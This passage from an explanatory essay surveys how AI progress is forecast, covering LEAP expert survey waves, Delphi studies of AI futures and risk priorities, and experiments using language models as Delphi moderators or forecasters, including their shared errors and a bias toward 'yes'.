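Forecasts for 2100 are even harder to check, because the date is decades away and each forecast assumes a pace of AI progress that may not happen. In Wave 9, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

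### What Delphi studies of AI now ask

Delphi studies of AI have continued alongside these exercises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review by Alon and colleagues of 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. But several of the best-known recent studies concern what people should do about AI rather than when it will reach a milestone.

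Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi panel for their agenda for AI forecasting research, published in a journal in 2021. The panel gave high priority to validating forecasts that have only partly resolved, judging the quality of performance measures, and making forecasts useful for decisions. LEAP's early results show why the first two matter.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has used a "Real-Time Delphi" to ask how governments and international bodies should manage the transition to AGI. Gordon, who worked on RAND's 1964 study, helped to develop this version of the method, which has no separate rounds. Panellists answer on a website, see the current summary of everyone's answers, and can return to change their own. This is quicker than waiting two months for the next questionnaire, but early answers may influence everyone who arrives later,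 and there may be no complete set of independent first answers to compare with the result.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts which AI risks deserve priority. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced three or more substantial works on it. The panel was better qualified than RAND's but not very varied. Of those who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa. Nine panelists worked for leading AI companies. Such a panel could be good at comparing risks that specialists already study but miss what matters most to people elsewhere.

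Rankings of priorities cannot be checked against events as date forecasts can, so the calibration of these studies cannot be measured. Agreement on priorities may still help funders and researchers coordinate, as defenders of Japan's surveys argue.

The main recent exception is Japan's 2024 national survey, which asked respondents to give dates for its AI topics, including general-purpose AI. Most of these forecasts cannot be scored yet.

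### Language models as moderators and panellists

Language models could take over some of the organisers' work. LEAP's first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanations, far more than any panellist could read, and FRI already uses both people and language models to judge their quality. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Calleo and Pilla's Real-Time AI Delphi, which uses generative models to help a panel reach consensus and may reduce the delays and dropouts that affect long studies.

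A model's summary could leave out an unusual but correct argument, and panellists would have no way of noticing. The false feedback experiment of 1971 showed how easily a summary can sway a panel's forecasts. Organisers could test whether model-written summaries make forecasts less accurate by giving half of a panel a summary written by a person and the other half one written by a model, then comparing their final forecasts.

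A more ambitious approach lets models answer as panellists. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had a language model work alongside small groups of senior experts on questions about exercise training. The model reproduced 95% of the conclusions of published expert panels, and its answers pointed in the same direction as those of senior experts 95% of the time, though they lacked practical nuance. This shows that a model can imitate an expert consensus, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can forecast, because the published conclusions, or the research behind them, may have been in its training data.

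In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) compared the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions about future events with that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. But the models' average forecasts were well above 50%, even though about half of the answers were "no". Taking the median could not remove this bias toward "yes" because the models shared it.

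In a second experiment, two models saw the median human forecast and revised their own, much as Delphi panellists do. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and original machine forecasts was more accurate still.

Newer models have changed the comparison with people, although the results depend on how one makes it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. The best model tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. One reader objected that the paper compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is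 fair, because taking the median made people's forecasts considerably more accurate in the 2022 tournament.

The results are also a year old, and better models have appeared since. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses more recent comparisons on Metaculus. It points out that the share of correct answers means nothing unless we know how hard the questions were, so people and models have to answer the same ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists expert, Metaculus and AI forecasts side by side, with the AI systems' reasons, but the forecasts were made on different dates, and later forecasters may have seen more news.

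In LEAP's Wave 5, superforecasters estimated when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, FRI's own test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that FRI's summary made them sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

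Suppose a panel of 20 models did replace one of 20 people. How much better than a single model would its median be? If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* members is worth only as much as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which might describe a varied human panel, 20 members are worth about four. With a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.6, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. These correlations are invented, but models do share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Assigning one model 20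 different roles, such as an economist and a roboticist, would probably give even less variety.

This is a particular problem for forecasts of AI because most models learned from much the same text, including the same published expert surveys, and their training data stops before the latest results. A simulated panel might forecast human-level AI for about 2047 because Grace and colleagues published that date, and its agreement with their survey would look like independent confirmation. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting models search for recent evidence and by recording human and machine forecasts separately before either group sees the other's.
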